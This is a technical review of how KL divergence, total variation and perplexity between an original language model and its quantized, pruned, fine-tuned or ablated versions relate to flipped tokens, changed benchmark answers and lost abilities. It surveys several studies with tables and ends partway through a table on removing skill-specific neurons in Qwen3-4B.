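If 1% of positions lie within 0.1 nats of a tie, the density there is about 0.10 per nat, and an average shift of 0.2 nats flips about 1% of tokens (½ × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.01). The calculation includes the half because only a shift towards the tie can cause a flip. In 372 tests, the median share of shifts towards the tie was 50.4%, so compression appears to push margins in both directions equally often.

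The flip rate scales roughly with the square root of KL, so a drop in KL overstates the drop in changed answers. Google's Gemma-3 models include versions trained to tolerate 4-bit quantization. After quantization, their KL was 29% to 57% of what the same 4-bit format produced in the ordinary models. Their flip rate was 55% to 77% of the ordinary models' rate, about what the square root predicts.

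The relationship held well for KL values from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats, but above 1 nat there were about 21% more flips than it predicts. Reducing the weights to 2 bits produced a KL of 8 to 18 nats and flipped 94% to 100% of tokens, so the flip rate could barely rise any further.

### Token flips in 802 changed models

Before 2026, researchers had reported correlations between distances and flips, but not how many flips a given distance implies. Felicio measured this on the 802 changed copies of 19 open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The study covers nine kinds of change: three methods of weight quantization, three of pruning, quantization of the intermediate results stored during generation, removal of layers, and random noise added to the weights.

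The five sets of text included school mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and Wikipedia passages. For most sets, the reference model wrote greedy continuations, and both models then scored the same tokens by teacher forcing. Many of the 802 copies share a model and a text, so Felicio treats the 54 model-text pairs as the independent units.

The flip rate is roughly equal to the mean total variation. The flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation of 0.03 therefore suggests that about 3% of tokens have flipped. The ratio was about 1.00 on mathematics problems and 1.21 on ordinary prose.

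KL has no such common scale. For a single model and text, the nine kinds of change followed nearly the same curve, and each deviated from it by an average of no more than 5.5%. Across the 54 pairings, however, the flip rate per unit of √KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565. At a KL of 0.04, this means flip rates from 2.6% to 11.3%.

This fourfold variation arises mostly because divergence is spread unevenly across tokens. A token with a KL of 1 nat adds as much to the mean as a hundred tokens with 0.01 nats each, but it can flip only once. This unevenness accounted for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the conversion factor.

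The difference between KL and total variation matters most when people compare published figures. Felicio took all pairs of changed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the model with more flips had the smaller distance.

| Models compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same original model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same original model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
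| Different original models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore nearly as good as total variation for ranking several interventions on one model and one text by how many flips they cause. An auditor who can run both models on the relevant text can count flips directly in the same single pass that computes either distance, so there is no need to estimate them.

The ratio of flips to total variation need not be close to one. Changes C and D in the three-token example had the same total variation, but only C caused a flip. If only two tokens compete at each position and the margins are evenly distributed near zero, average flips and average total variation match. Real text departs from these conditions in two ways, whose effects largely cancel. Small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. Tokens outside the top two also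 gain and lose probability, which increases total variation, usually without causing a flip.

The match also depends on compression disturbing the logits much as random noise would. When Felicio simulated random noise with the same KL as each compressed model, the simulation predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3%. Fine-tuning and editing push the outputs in chosen directions, so an auditor has less reason to expect the same ratio in fine-tuned or edited models. Felicio says fine-tuned models must be checked.

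### Predictions that failed

Felicio also registered predictions before collecting new data, which is a better test than fitting a curve to existing data. The first test covered Python programs written by eight of the same models.

| Registered prediction for programming text | Models that passed, of 8 |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 |
| Median flips per unit of total variation between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 |
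| Every compression method stays within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 |
| Average total variation is 0.44 to 0.51 times average √KL per token | 4 |
| Predicted flips per unit of √KL are within 15% of the measured value | 3 |

The successes for total variation are less impressive than they look because the permitted range was wide, though the measured ratios lay between 0.98 and 1.05. Requiring every method to stay within 5.5% of the KL curve was unusually strict, and only 38% of the original pairings would have met that requirement. Even so, the failures on programs were large, with one method deviating from the curve by 43%. In models with half their weights pruned, divergence was spread more evenly across tokens than in the others, so they had more flips than would be expected from their KL. When Felicio repeated the comparison with total variation, the median deviation fell from 7.5% to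 2.7%, but this analysis was not registered.

For the second test, Felicio used three models from outside the original study and included compressed versions that run on real low-precision software, whereas most of the earlier compression had been simulated. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 in 37 of 38 such versions. Other predictions failed on programming text, where the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. For Mistral-Nemo, too many individual copies also fell outside the expected range on programs and ordinary prose.

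Felicio then used the conversion from one text to predict flips on another text with the same model. The median error for total variation ranged from 9.5% to 15.6% across models, and Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10%. KL errors ranged from 34% to 53%. An 8-bit floating-point format remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers.

These results cover compression more thoroughly than the interventions that interpretability researchers use. Layer removal, the closest thing to ablation in the study, accounts for only 24 of the 802 copies. It also caused about 5.5% fewer flips than the KL curve predicted, the only statistically significant deviation among the nine kinds of change. Felicio did not test activation patching, editing or ordinary fine-tuning.

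### From changed tokens to changed answers

A token flip changes an answer only if the answer depends on that token. Dutta and colleagues had counted changed answers directly two years earlier. They applied six quantization schemes to chat versions of Llama-2 and Yi and tested the models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed within about two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

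The 13.6% figure comes from an 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where accuracy fell by 2.4 points. About 8.0% of all answers therefore went from right to wrong, and 5.6% went from wrong to right. A further 7.3% changed from one wrong option to another, a change that Dutta and colleagues do not count as a flip.

Accuracy was less stable for the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which has no chat training. The same 8-bit scheme lowered its MMLU accuracy by 8.0 points and flipped 28.5% of its answers.

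Across the combinations of chat model and quantization scheme, KL divergence and answer flips on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.981. Both are distance metrics, so the correlation shows that KL tracks how many answers change between right and wrong, not how many get worse. The combinations also ranged from nearly unchanged models to heavily changed ones, which makes a high rank correlation easier to obtain.

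Changes in both directions largely cancelled because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. For Llama-2 70B on MMLU, the average margin between the best two options was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Because the original model got 63.2% of the questions right, these changes affected about 3.2% and 4.9% of all questions. Roughly half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the one in three expected from a random switch, because the remaining options are not equally likely. The model therefore lost about 3.2% of all questions and gained about 2.4%, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

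The cancellation depends on how hard the test is for the model. A model that gets 95% of questions right has few wrong answers that a disturbance could correct. Easy tests also tend to produce fewer flips in total, because the model is usually more confident. With the same 4-bit scheme, 5.7% to 10.9% of answers flipped on MMLU and 3.8% to 6.7% on the easier physical-reasoning test PIQA.

Answers that the model works out over many tokens seem to flip more often. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-bit version of a Cohere model had the same accuracy as the original, 69.5%, although 12.4% of its answers had flipped. The two models can diverge at many tokens in each solution, and a single changed number can make the final answer wrong.

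### The first divergent token

When both models generate freely, their texts separate at the first token flip. *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to measure when this happens. The reference model continues a prompt greedily. The changed model then scores the continuation in a single pass, and the researcher finds the first position where its top choice differs from the reference model's token. Both models would have written the same text on their own up to that position, so this is exactly where their greedy outputs would separate, even though the measurement uses teacher forcing.

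They also measure the share of divergent tokens over the whole continuation, which is the token flip rate on text written by the reference model. They prove that two models can have almost identical perplexities while their top choices differ at every position. The proof makes the gap between the top two choices tiny at every position, then raises the second choice just enough to put it first.

Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of a Llama-2 model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 throughout, but the share of WikiText-2 tokens that the model would have chosen fell from 61.3% to 58.2% at a KL divergence of 0.20, and to 42.5% at 1.86.

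Felicio's figures allow a rough estimate of how soon two models' outputs start to differ. At a mean KL of 0.01 nats, the median conversion factors imply a flip rate of about 2.2% on mathematics problems and 4.6% on ordinary prose. If flips occurred independently, the first would come after about 45 tokens of mathematics or 22 tokens of prose, and only about 1% of 200-token mathematical solutions would contain none. Flips occur in clusters, so the share of solutions without any is probably higher.

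Deiseroth and colleagues used the first divergent token to choose which parts of Llama-2 7B to quantize, and compared the results with those from choosing by perplexity.

| Version of Llama-2 7B | Mean tokens before divergence | Perplexity | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.472 | 50.79 |
| 8-bit, all components, special treatment of extreme values | 36.1 | 5.505 | 50.81 |
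| 8-bit, 150 components chosen by perplexity | 46.3 | 5.500 | 50.72 |
| 8-bit, 150 components chosen by first divergent token | 71.7 | 5.489 | 50.75 |
| 4-bit, all components | 11.1 | 5.665 | 48.34 |

The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they used the same measure to select components and to judge the outcome. The versions also differ in their number of components. Still, the measure clearly separated 8-bit models that perplexity and benchmarks barely distinguished.

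A late first divergence is good evidence that the changed model will reproduce the original's text, but an early one is much weaker evidence of harm, because two correct solutions can differ from the first word. The 4-bit model diverged soonest and had the lowest benchmark score. However, the 8-bit version with all components quantized diverged after 36 tokens on average and scored no lower than the original.

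## When a larger distance means a lower score

A changed answer lowers the score only if the old answer was right and the new one is wrong. Distance grows both when right answers become wrong and when wrong answers become right, so a larger distance goes with a lower score only where the first kind of change is more common. It usually is among badly damaged models, but among models that stay close to the reference, the difference is small and hard to detect.

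### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues describe the link between flips and scores with a simple identity. On a test of N questions, the volume is the number of answers that flip between right and wrong, and the direction is the share of those flips that are improvements. Then

new score = old score + volume × (2 × direction − 1) / N

The last term is the number of improvements minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions. Suppose an intervention flips 60 answers on a test of 500 questions.

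| Improvements | Regressions | Direction | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1.0 | +12 points |
| 30 | 30 | 0.5 | none |
| 18 | 42 | 0.3 | −4.8 points |
| 0 | 60 | 0.0 | −12 points |

An auditor who knew only the volume could tell that the score had moved by at most 12 points, but not in which direction. The identity holds for any intervention because it depends only on counts of answers. It is exact when every question is marked right or wrong and has equal weight, and approximate for tests such as MMLU, whose official score averages over subject categories.

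The reference model's accuracy limits how many flips can be improvements. If the reference got 95% of the 500 questions right, only 25 answers could improve. Sixty flips would then include at least 35 regressions and lower the score by at least 2 percentage points.

Severe damage lowers the direction further. Suppose the reference model gets 70% of a set of four-option questions right, and an intervention leaves it guessing at random. About 52.5% of all answers go from right to wrong and 7.5% go from wrong to right, so the direction is 7.5/60, or 0.125, and the score falls to 25%. Any method that reduces this model to guessing will give the same result.

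Mild interventions have no such constraint. In Dutta and colleagues' 4-bit version of Llama-2 70B, the flips on MMLU had a direction of about 0.43. When the direction is this close to one half, a small difference between two compression methods can decide which scores higher.

### Correlations in 69 quantized models

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can rank real models by quality, using 28 published versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2.17 to 6.14 bits per weight) and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B (1.88 to 9.84 bits per weight). The benchmarks covered programming, following instructions, calling software tools and mathematics, including a set of problems presented as images. Each model's composite score was the plain average of its benchmark scores. MMLU counted towards the composite for Devstral only, because of the answer-format problem in the Qwen models.

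They measured KL on Wikipedia text and split each set of models at a cut-off of 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. In the table, a rank correlation of −1 would mean the score fell every time KL rose, and 0 would mean the two orderings were unrelated.

| Models | Qwen: number | Qwen: KL and score | Devstral: number | Devstral: KL and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | −0.72 | 41 | −0.86 |
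| Below the cut-off | 17 | 0.00 | 16 | −0.24 |
| Above the cut-off | 11 | −0.80 | 25 | −0.94 |

Heavily compressed models account for most of the overall correlation because they have large distances and low scores. They produce a strong trend even if KL does not rank the better models correctly, and someone choosing a version to use would normally compare only those better models.

The pattern varied between tasks. Above the cut-off, every Devstral benchmark had a correlation of −0.81 or stronger. Correlations for the 11 Qwen models above the cut-off were less consistent, at only −0.07 for following instructions and −0.25 for calling tools. Below the cut-off, two Qwen benchmarks still had significant negative correlations: the visual mathematics test with step-by-step reasoning switched on (−0.51) and MMLU (−0.54). The answer-format problem makes the MMLU score hard to interpret.

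The near-baseline models differed in how many answers they changed, and KL tracked those differences. Below the cut-off, its correlation with volume was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with direction were −0.14 and −0.41, neither significant. Across all models, the correlations with direction strengthened to −0.70 and −0.86, as one would expect when severe damage leaves few improvements.

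As distance grows, the share of flips that are improvements can rise while the score falls. In tool calling, across the 28 Qwen models, this share tended to rise with KL (correlation 0.44), while the score tended to fall (−0.71). This can happen whenever improvements remain a minority of flips. If three of ten flips are improvements, the model gets a net four fewer questions right, but if 40 of 100 are, it gets 20 fewer right.

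Changing the metric did not restore the ranking. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants, including the median and high percentiles of KL, several forms of perplexity change, top-1 agreement, longer passages, and responses to instructions in place of Wikipedia articles. Below the cut-off, every variant's correlation with the composite score was between −0.25 and 0.25. These results rule out a poor choice of summary statistic as the explanation, but they are weaker evidence than 14 independent tests would be, because every variant was applied to the same few models and most of them probably rank those models in similar ways.

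### Problems with the near-baseline comparison

The cut-off is partly circular. Nikolić and colleagues define the near-baseline group by a KL value below which the correlation with quality is not significant, so the lack of a significant correlation in that group is part of its definition. They call the cut-offs descriptive and advise against using them as general rules.

Each group also has only 16 or 17 models, so a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral, so moderately strong negative correlations remain possible in both groups. The paper acknowledges that these intervals do not show that the correlation is exactly zero.

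Restricting the range of KL weakens any correlation, even if the underlying relationship is the same throughout. In the published scores, the composite falls from 72.4 for the Qwen model with the smallest KL to 65.4 for the one with the largest, while KL rises by 0.265 nats. A linear decline would amount to only roughly 1.3 points across the near-baseline group, whose scores range over 2.4 points, from 70.7 to 73.1.

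For Devstral, a similar line drawn up to a KL of 0.27 predicts a fall of about 0.4 points across the near-baseline group, where the scores range over 2.1 points. Scores could therefore fall steadily from zero distance onward without the trend being visible among 16 models.

All four researchers work at ByteShape, a company that published 10 of the 28 Qwen models and 8 of the 41 Devstral models. Its Qwen models tend to have a higher KL than rivals of about the same size, so ByteShape benefits if customers stop choosing by KL. The two ByteShape models in the near-baseline Qwen group have the group's largest KL values, and one has the highest composite score of all 28 Qwen models. Without those two, the correlation among the remaining 15 is about −0.28 instead of 0.00. That is still far from significant, but it is close to the Devstral result and suggests a weak relationship more than no relationship.

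Nikolić and colleagues also repeated the analysis without a KL cut-off, selecting every model that kept at least 99% of the reference model's composite score. This gave 18 Qwen and 22 Devstral models, with correlations of −0.07 and −0.23, again not significant. When they admitted models with larger losses, the expected relationship returned, reaching −0.41 for Devstral at a permitted loss of 2% and −0.55 for Qwen at 2.5%.

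This check removes the circular cut-off but restricts the range of scores. Selecting models because their scores are similar makes the remaining differences hard for any measure to predict. This selection also excludes models that fit the expected pattern. In the Qwen set, the new rule dropped a model with a fairly high KL of 0.045 and a low score of 70.7, and added two ByteShape models with even higher KL and better scores.

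The evidence is good enough to advise against choosing between near-baseline models by KL, but it does not establish that distance and quality are unrelated among these models. Establishing that would require more models from more publishers, and enough questions to measure differences of less than a point.

### KL on individual questions

Average KL over Wikipedia might be the wrong measurement for a programming test, so Nikolić and colleagues measured KL on the models' responses to individual LiveCodeBench problems. For each of five near-baseline Qwen models, the geometric mean of KL was between 8% and 22% higher on the problems the model failed than on those it passed. This weak signal may not reflect damage from quantization, because a difficult problem could make a model both less certain and more likely to fail.

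They then tested whether KL could be used to choose the better of two models for each problem. They paired one ByteShape model with each of five others and kept only the problems that exactly one of the pair solved. The model with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it between 42.3% and 49.4% of the time, depending on the pair. With 163 to 190 problems per pair, the lowest figure is about two standard errors below the 50% expected by chance.

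This test is limited because it compared models with very different average KL. The ByteShape model averaged 0.069 on Wikipedia text, just above the near-baseline cut-off and at least twice the average of any of its five rivals. If its KL was also higher on most programming problems, the rule would nearly always have selected the rival, and the test would mostly have measured which model was better at programming. Pairs of models with similar average KL would give a fairer test of whether KL on a single question helps.

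### Adding noise in measured doses

Published models differ in many ways besides KL, so a correlation among them cannot isolate the effect of distance. Helcig and colleagues controlled the size of the disturbance by adding random noise to the weights of six models, scaled to the spread of values in each weight matrix. At each noise level, they measured KL and tested the models on reasoning, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and finding information in long texts.

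Every model kept its original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 nats, and accuracy declined beyond that. Mathematics and programming were the most sensitive, finding information in long texts was the most robust, and larger models generally tolerated larger distances. At small distances, the decline was approximately linear:

share of original score retained ≈ 1 − α × KL

The slope α depends on the model. Helcig and colleagues estimate it by benchmarking a single compressed version, then use the formula to find the KL at which the model should still meet a target score. Their measurements of two existing quantization methods, QTIP and YAQA, can be used to test the formula on real compression.

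| Model and method | Bits | KL (nats) | Average score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, QTIP | 4 | 0.0172 | 97.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QTIP | 3 | 0.0510 | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, QTIP | 4 | 0.0244 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, YAQA | 4 | 0.0150 | 99.5% |

The 4-bit version of the smaller Llama lost 2.06% of its score at a KL of 0.0172 nats, a slope of about 1.2 per nat. To retain 99% of its score, the model would need a KL below about 0.008 nats. The same slope predicts a 6.1% loss for the 3-bit version, which actually lost 4.0%. Helcig and colleagues warn that the linear rule fails under aggressive compression and advise against calibrating it on a 3-bit model.

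The slope does not transfer between models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it predicts a loss of 2.9% for QTIP, but the measured loss was 0.1%. Within that larger model, YAQA had a smaller KL than QTIP but retained 0.4 percentage points less of the score, which is well within the roughly 1% variation between runs of an unmodified model.

Even a correct prediction of a model's average score can miss a large loss on one test. A uniform 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B kept 97.6% of the original model's average score, but accuracy on a version of MMLU with written reasoning fell from 71.2% to 60.0%. No other benchmark in that comparison changed by as much as 2 points.

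### Reconciling the correlations with the noise experiments

The noise experiments show that pushing a model further in random directions eventually lowers its scores, which is consistent with the strong correlations among heavily compressed models. The two studies also broadly agree about small distances, since KL can't be used to rank models by accuracy when it has no visible effect on accuracy. With a slope of 1.2, a KL of 0.01 nats would lower the score by 1.2%, so a flat region and a gentle linear decline would look much the same on most benchmarks.

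The two studies' thresholds are not directly comparable. Helcig and colleagues calculate KL over only the reference model's ten most probable tokens and use their own calibration text, while Nikolić and colleagues use Wikipedia text for their main results. A value of 0.01 in the first study therefore has no fixed equivalent in the second, and neither study supports 0.01 as a universal safety limit.

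More importantly, the noise experiments increase the amount of one kind of damage, while publishers of quantized models use different formats and protect different layers. Two of their models can therefore have the same KL for different reasons. If one method mostly disturbs tokens that affect the answer and another mostly changes wording, the models' scores can differ at the same distance. An auditor cannot tell which of two methods is safer just from knowing that more noise does more harm.

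Combined results from separate studies also suggest that a larger share of flips go from right to wrong as distance grows. Felicio found that token flips grow roughly with the square root of KL. If answer flips did the same while the loss of accuracy grew in proportion to KL, quadrupling KL would double the number of flips and quadruple the net loss, so the net loss per flip would double. This fits the trend among heavily compressed models, though answer flips may not follow the same law as token flips.

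The studies conflict on programming. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that code should tolerate departures from the reference because many different programs can meet the same specification, while small deviations in a mathematical solution can compound. But Helcig and colleagues found that programming and mathematics were both among the most sensitive tasks. One wrong symbol can break a program, and neither study examined enough individual errors to determine whether this matters more than the variety of correct programs.

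Developers of quantization methods still treat a smaller KL as progress. *G2PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses KL as the training target for a network's final block and reports both lower KL and better task accuracy than competing methods. These results fit all of the evidence so far, because a method that reduces random damage should improve both measures. They do not show that the smaller KL caused the better accuracy, or that the same relationship would hold for a different method.

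### Two pruning methods at the same distance

Comparing two methods at the same KL shows a much larger discrepancy than any among the near-baseline models. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that each produced a KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K. Magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also factors in the typical size of each weight's input, raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

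The two versions flipped tokens at nearly the same rate, as expected at equal KL on the same model and text. The 38-point gap must therefore come from which tokens changed or from what happened after they changed. The volume-direction identity implies that magnitude pruning turned at least a third of all answers from right to wrong.

One possible explanation is that teacher forcing hides a large difference in how well the two versions recover from their own mistakes. In a real test, each version has to continue from any mistake it makes. The comparison does not test this explanation.

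The result comes from a single comparison on one model and one benchmark, which Felicio reports without a confidence interval. Wanda's gain could be due to chance, but a loss of 33 points is much harder to explain that way unless the test was very small. The loss is a strong reason not to use a KL threshold from one compression method to approve a model made with another.

### A mixed result from SemanticFold

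Most of these studies measure KL on one text and ability on another. *SemanticFold* (Liu and Huang, 2026) measures both at the same position, the point in the prompt where the model has to answer. Its method keeps the model's weights frozen and adds a small trained component that merges neighbouring activations inside the network and adjusts the results, so that later layers process a shorter sequence.

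The experiments tested Qwen3-1.7B on 450 reasoning questions from nine tasks, with each answer restricted to a fixed list of options. The full method shortened the model's internal sequence by about 41%. Other versions isolated or modified parts of the method.

| Version | KL at the answer (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 34.4% |
| Learned adjustment only, no merging | 0.097 | 34.9% |
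| Merging, with the end of the prompt protected | 0.527 | 31.3% |
| Merging, with unmerged activations copied exactly | 1.281 | 28.9% |
| Full method | 1.404 | 29.8% |

Accuracy mostly fell as KL rose. Of the four altered versions, the one with the smallest KL was the most accurate, and the two with the largest KL were the least accurate. However, the differences in accuracy are less certain than they appear in the table. Protecting the end of the prompt reduced the full method's KL by 62% but improved accuracy by only 1.6 points, or seven questions. The 95% interval for that improvement runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 6.2, so it includes both further damage and complete recovery.

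Liu and Huang call the result mixed and conclude that closeness to the original distribution is informative but does not guarantee recovery. The study is too small to estimate how much accuracy a given reduction in KL should restore, but it shows that measuring the distance at the answer itself does not remove the uncertainty.

Perplexity was misleading in the same model. On 50 Wikipedia-based passages, the full method lowered perplexity by about 13%, which would normally count as an improvement. On 500 separate reasoning questions, the model's accuracy fell by 5.2 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.8. The trained component had learned from similar passages, and the learned adjustment lowered perplexity even more without merging activations. Training had apparently adapted the model to that kind of text, while merging harmed its answers.

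Whether accuracy rose or fell also depended on the questions. In SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model, accuracy fell by 4 points on one set of reasoning questions. On a different set it rose from 22.4% to 26.7%, even though that test shortened the sequence slightly more.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning is meant to change the model's answers, so a large distance on the new task may mean that training worked. Suppose a model gets 200 of 500 new questions right before training and 400 afterwards, with 220 improvements and 20 regressions. The volume is 240 and the direction is 0.92, so the score rises by 40 points. If the same training also flips 60 of 500 answers on an older task, with 18 improvements and 42 regressions, the score on that task falls by 4.8 points.

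An auditor would like to predict how fine-tuning has affected a model's older abilities without testing each one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes predicting this from the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. The paper compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own attempts. When the two methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better. The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence, whichever method had produced it.

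How far training moves a model may depend on where the training examples come from. A model that learns from its own attempts strengthens answers it was already fairly likely to give, so it tends to settle on a solution close to its starting point. Supervised examples can pull it towards much more distant solutions, even when closer ones would work equally well.

Unlike when ranking quantized models, the auditor here compares several ways of teaching one model the same skill, so the intended improvement is roughly constant and the remaining distance may reflect unnecessary change. Comparing a model trained on a difficult new skill with one that barely needed training would remove that control, since the first might have a larger KL because it had more to learn.

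Even if KL reliably correlated with average forgetting, it would not identify which abilities the model had lost. Two training runs could have the same KL on medical questions while one damaged the model's programming and the other its Turkish.

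## Small average shifts that hide a lost ability

A model can lose an ability while its average distance from the reference barely changes, because ordinary text rarely requires any one ability. The average combines the few tokens where the loss matters with thousands where it does not.

Suppose predicting one token in 1,000 requires some ability. An intervention causes a KL of 5 nats at each of those tokens and no change elsewhere. If the reference model gave the right token a probability near 1, the changed model gives it about 0.7%. The ability is effectively gone, but the mean KL over all tokens is 0.005 nats. Helcig and colleagues report a similar KL, 0.004 nats, for a quantized Llama model that met their distribution-lossless standard.

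| Share of tokens that need the ability | Mean KL (nats) | Mean total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, the mean KL is smaller than the 0.0011 nats that Yang and colleagues measured between two runs of the same unmodified model.

Total variation is worse than KL for finding a narrow loss, because it gives a token where the model fails completely no more weight than a hundred tokens that each shift by 0.01. KL gives rare failures more weight, which helps an auditor here even though it made KL a poorer predictor of token flips.

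If the text contains no tokens that need the ability, no summary of the distances can reveal the loss, and more text of the same kind will not help. Distances measured on English web pages, for example, show only how much the model's predictions have changed on that kind of text.

### Perplexity on long documents

Researchers have studied dilution most closely in long documents. A model can predict most words of a government report from the few sentences before them, and only occasionally needs a detail from forty pages earlier. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama-2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts.

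Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to individual tokens. They used LongEval, a test that gives a model a long list of labelled lines and asks for the number on one of them. The expected answer repeats the label before giving the number, so a model can predict most of the answer without finding the line. For two models tested at several prompt lengths, accuracy correlated strongly with perplexity on the number but had almost no relationship with perplexity on the other tokens.

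Natural text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues find the important tokens by comparison. A strong evaluator model predicts each token twice, once from the whole preceding document and once from roughly the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

- The full document raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which makes it over seven times as probable.
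- Its probability given the full document is above about 13.5%, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict in any case.

On LongEval, where the right answers are known, the two measures together separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy. Fang and colleagues then computed various models' perplexity on government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-document benchmarks. A useful perplexity measure should correlate strongly and negatively with those scores.

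| Tokens included in perplexity | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All, with more weight on those that depend on distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Key tokens only | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that key tokens made up 1.42% of the text in 10,000 government reports of about 32,000 tokens each. If a model's loss rose by 2 nats on every key token and stayed the same elsewhere, its overall perplexity would rise by only about 3%.

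These correlations compare different models rather than one model before and after an intervention, but a training experiment gives some causal support. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long books, giving extra weight to tokens that depended on distant text. After 100 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after ordinary training. This was the largest gain. When the training data was scientific papers instead, both methods led to a score of 18% after 100 steps.

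Other work mostly confirms that plain averages are unreliable measures of long-context ability. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that neither pretraining loss nor loss on long texts tracked this ability. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), a method for stretching the context window cut Llama-2-7B's perplexity on an arithmetic task from over 100 to 4.39 at 8,192 tokens, but the paper warns that such a fall can overstate the model's ability to reason over long inputs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) is more favourable to perplexity, partly because of the key-token results.

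Perplexity can still reveal a complete breakdown. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity rose sharply once a text exceeded the length a model could handle at all. Within that length, perplexity was less sensitive to a gradual decline than a retrieval task was.

### Switching off retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, intervened directly on a model to remove its ability to look things up in a text. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated document, asked the model about it, and recorded how often each head attended most strongly to the exact token the model was copying. Only about 3% to 6% of heads, which they call retrieval heads, did this for more than a tenth of the hidden sentence.

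Switching off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50. Switching off random heads did much less harm. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads lowered a Mistral model's word-overlap score by up to 23.1%.

The damaged models still wrote good English. The hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, but one damaged model suggested going to the beach. Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads affect factual accuracy but not language ability. But they measured neither perplexity nor KL on ordinary text, so their evidence for intact language is that the sentences read well. Ordinary prose also repeats names and phrases from earlier in the text, so a distance measured on it might have registered some of the damage.

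Later work has reproduced the effect of removing these heads, though its size varies. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) switched off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2, and accuracy at finding the hidden sentence fell from 100% to zero. In Qwen2.5, switching off 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 58%. Switching off equal numbers of random heads made no difference in either model. Tests that remove a fixed list of heads may understate how much a model depends on retrieval heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identified the heads active at each generated token and found that removing those did more harm than removing the same number from a fixed list.

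A task test can also miss this loss. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. Removing retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered immediately, but performance fell significantly when it reasoned in writing, which requires referring back to the question.

### Removing the neurons behind one skill

In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed neurons associated with one skill and computed distances separately on programming, mathematics and Wikipedia text, a measurement Wu and colleagues did not make.

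Wang and colleagues rank neurons, the individual units within a layer, by how consistently they contribute to that layer's output while the model solves one kind of problem. They exclude neurons that also rank highly on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then set the top 1% of the remaining neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B to zero, separately for attention modules and for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a layer that process each token on its own. They selected the neurons using either MBPP+, a set of Python tasks, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

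| Neurons removed | KL, WikiText-2 | KL, MBPP+ | Accuracy, MBPP+ | KL, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 82.3% | 0 | 94.4% |
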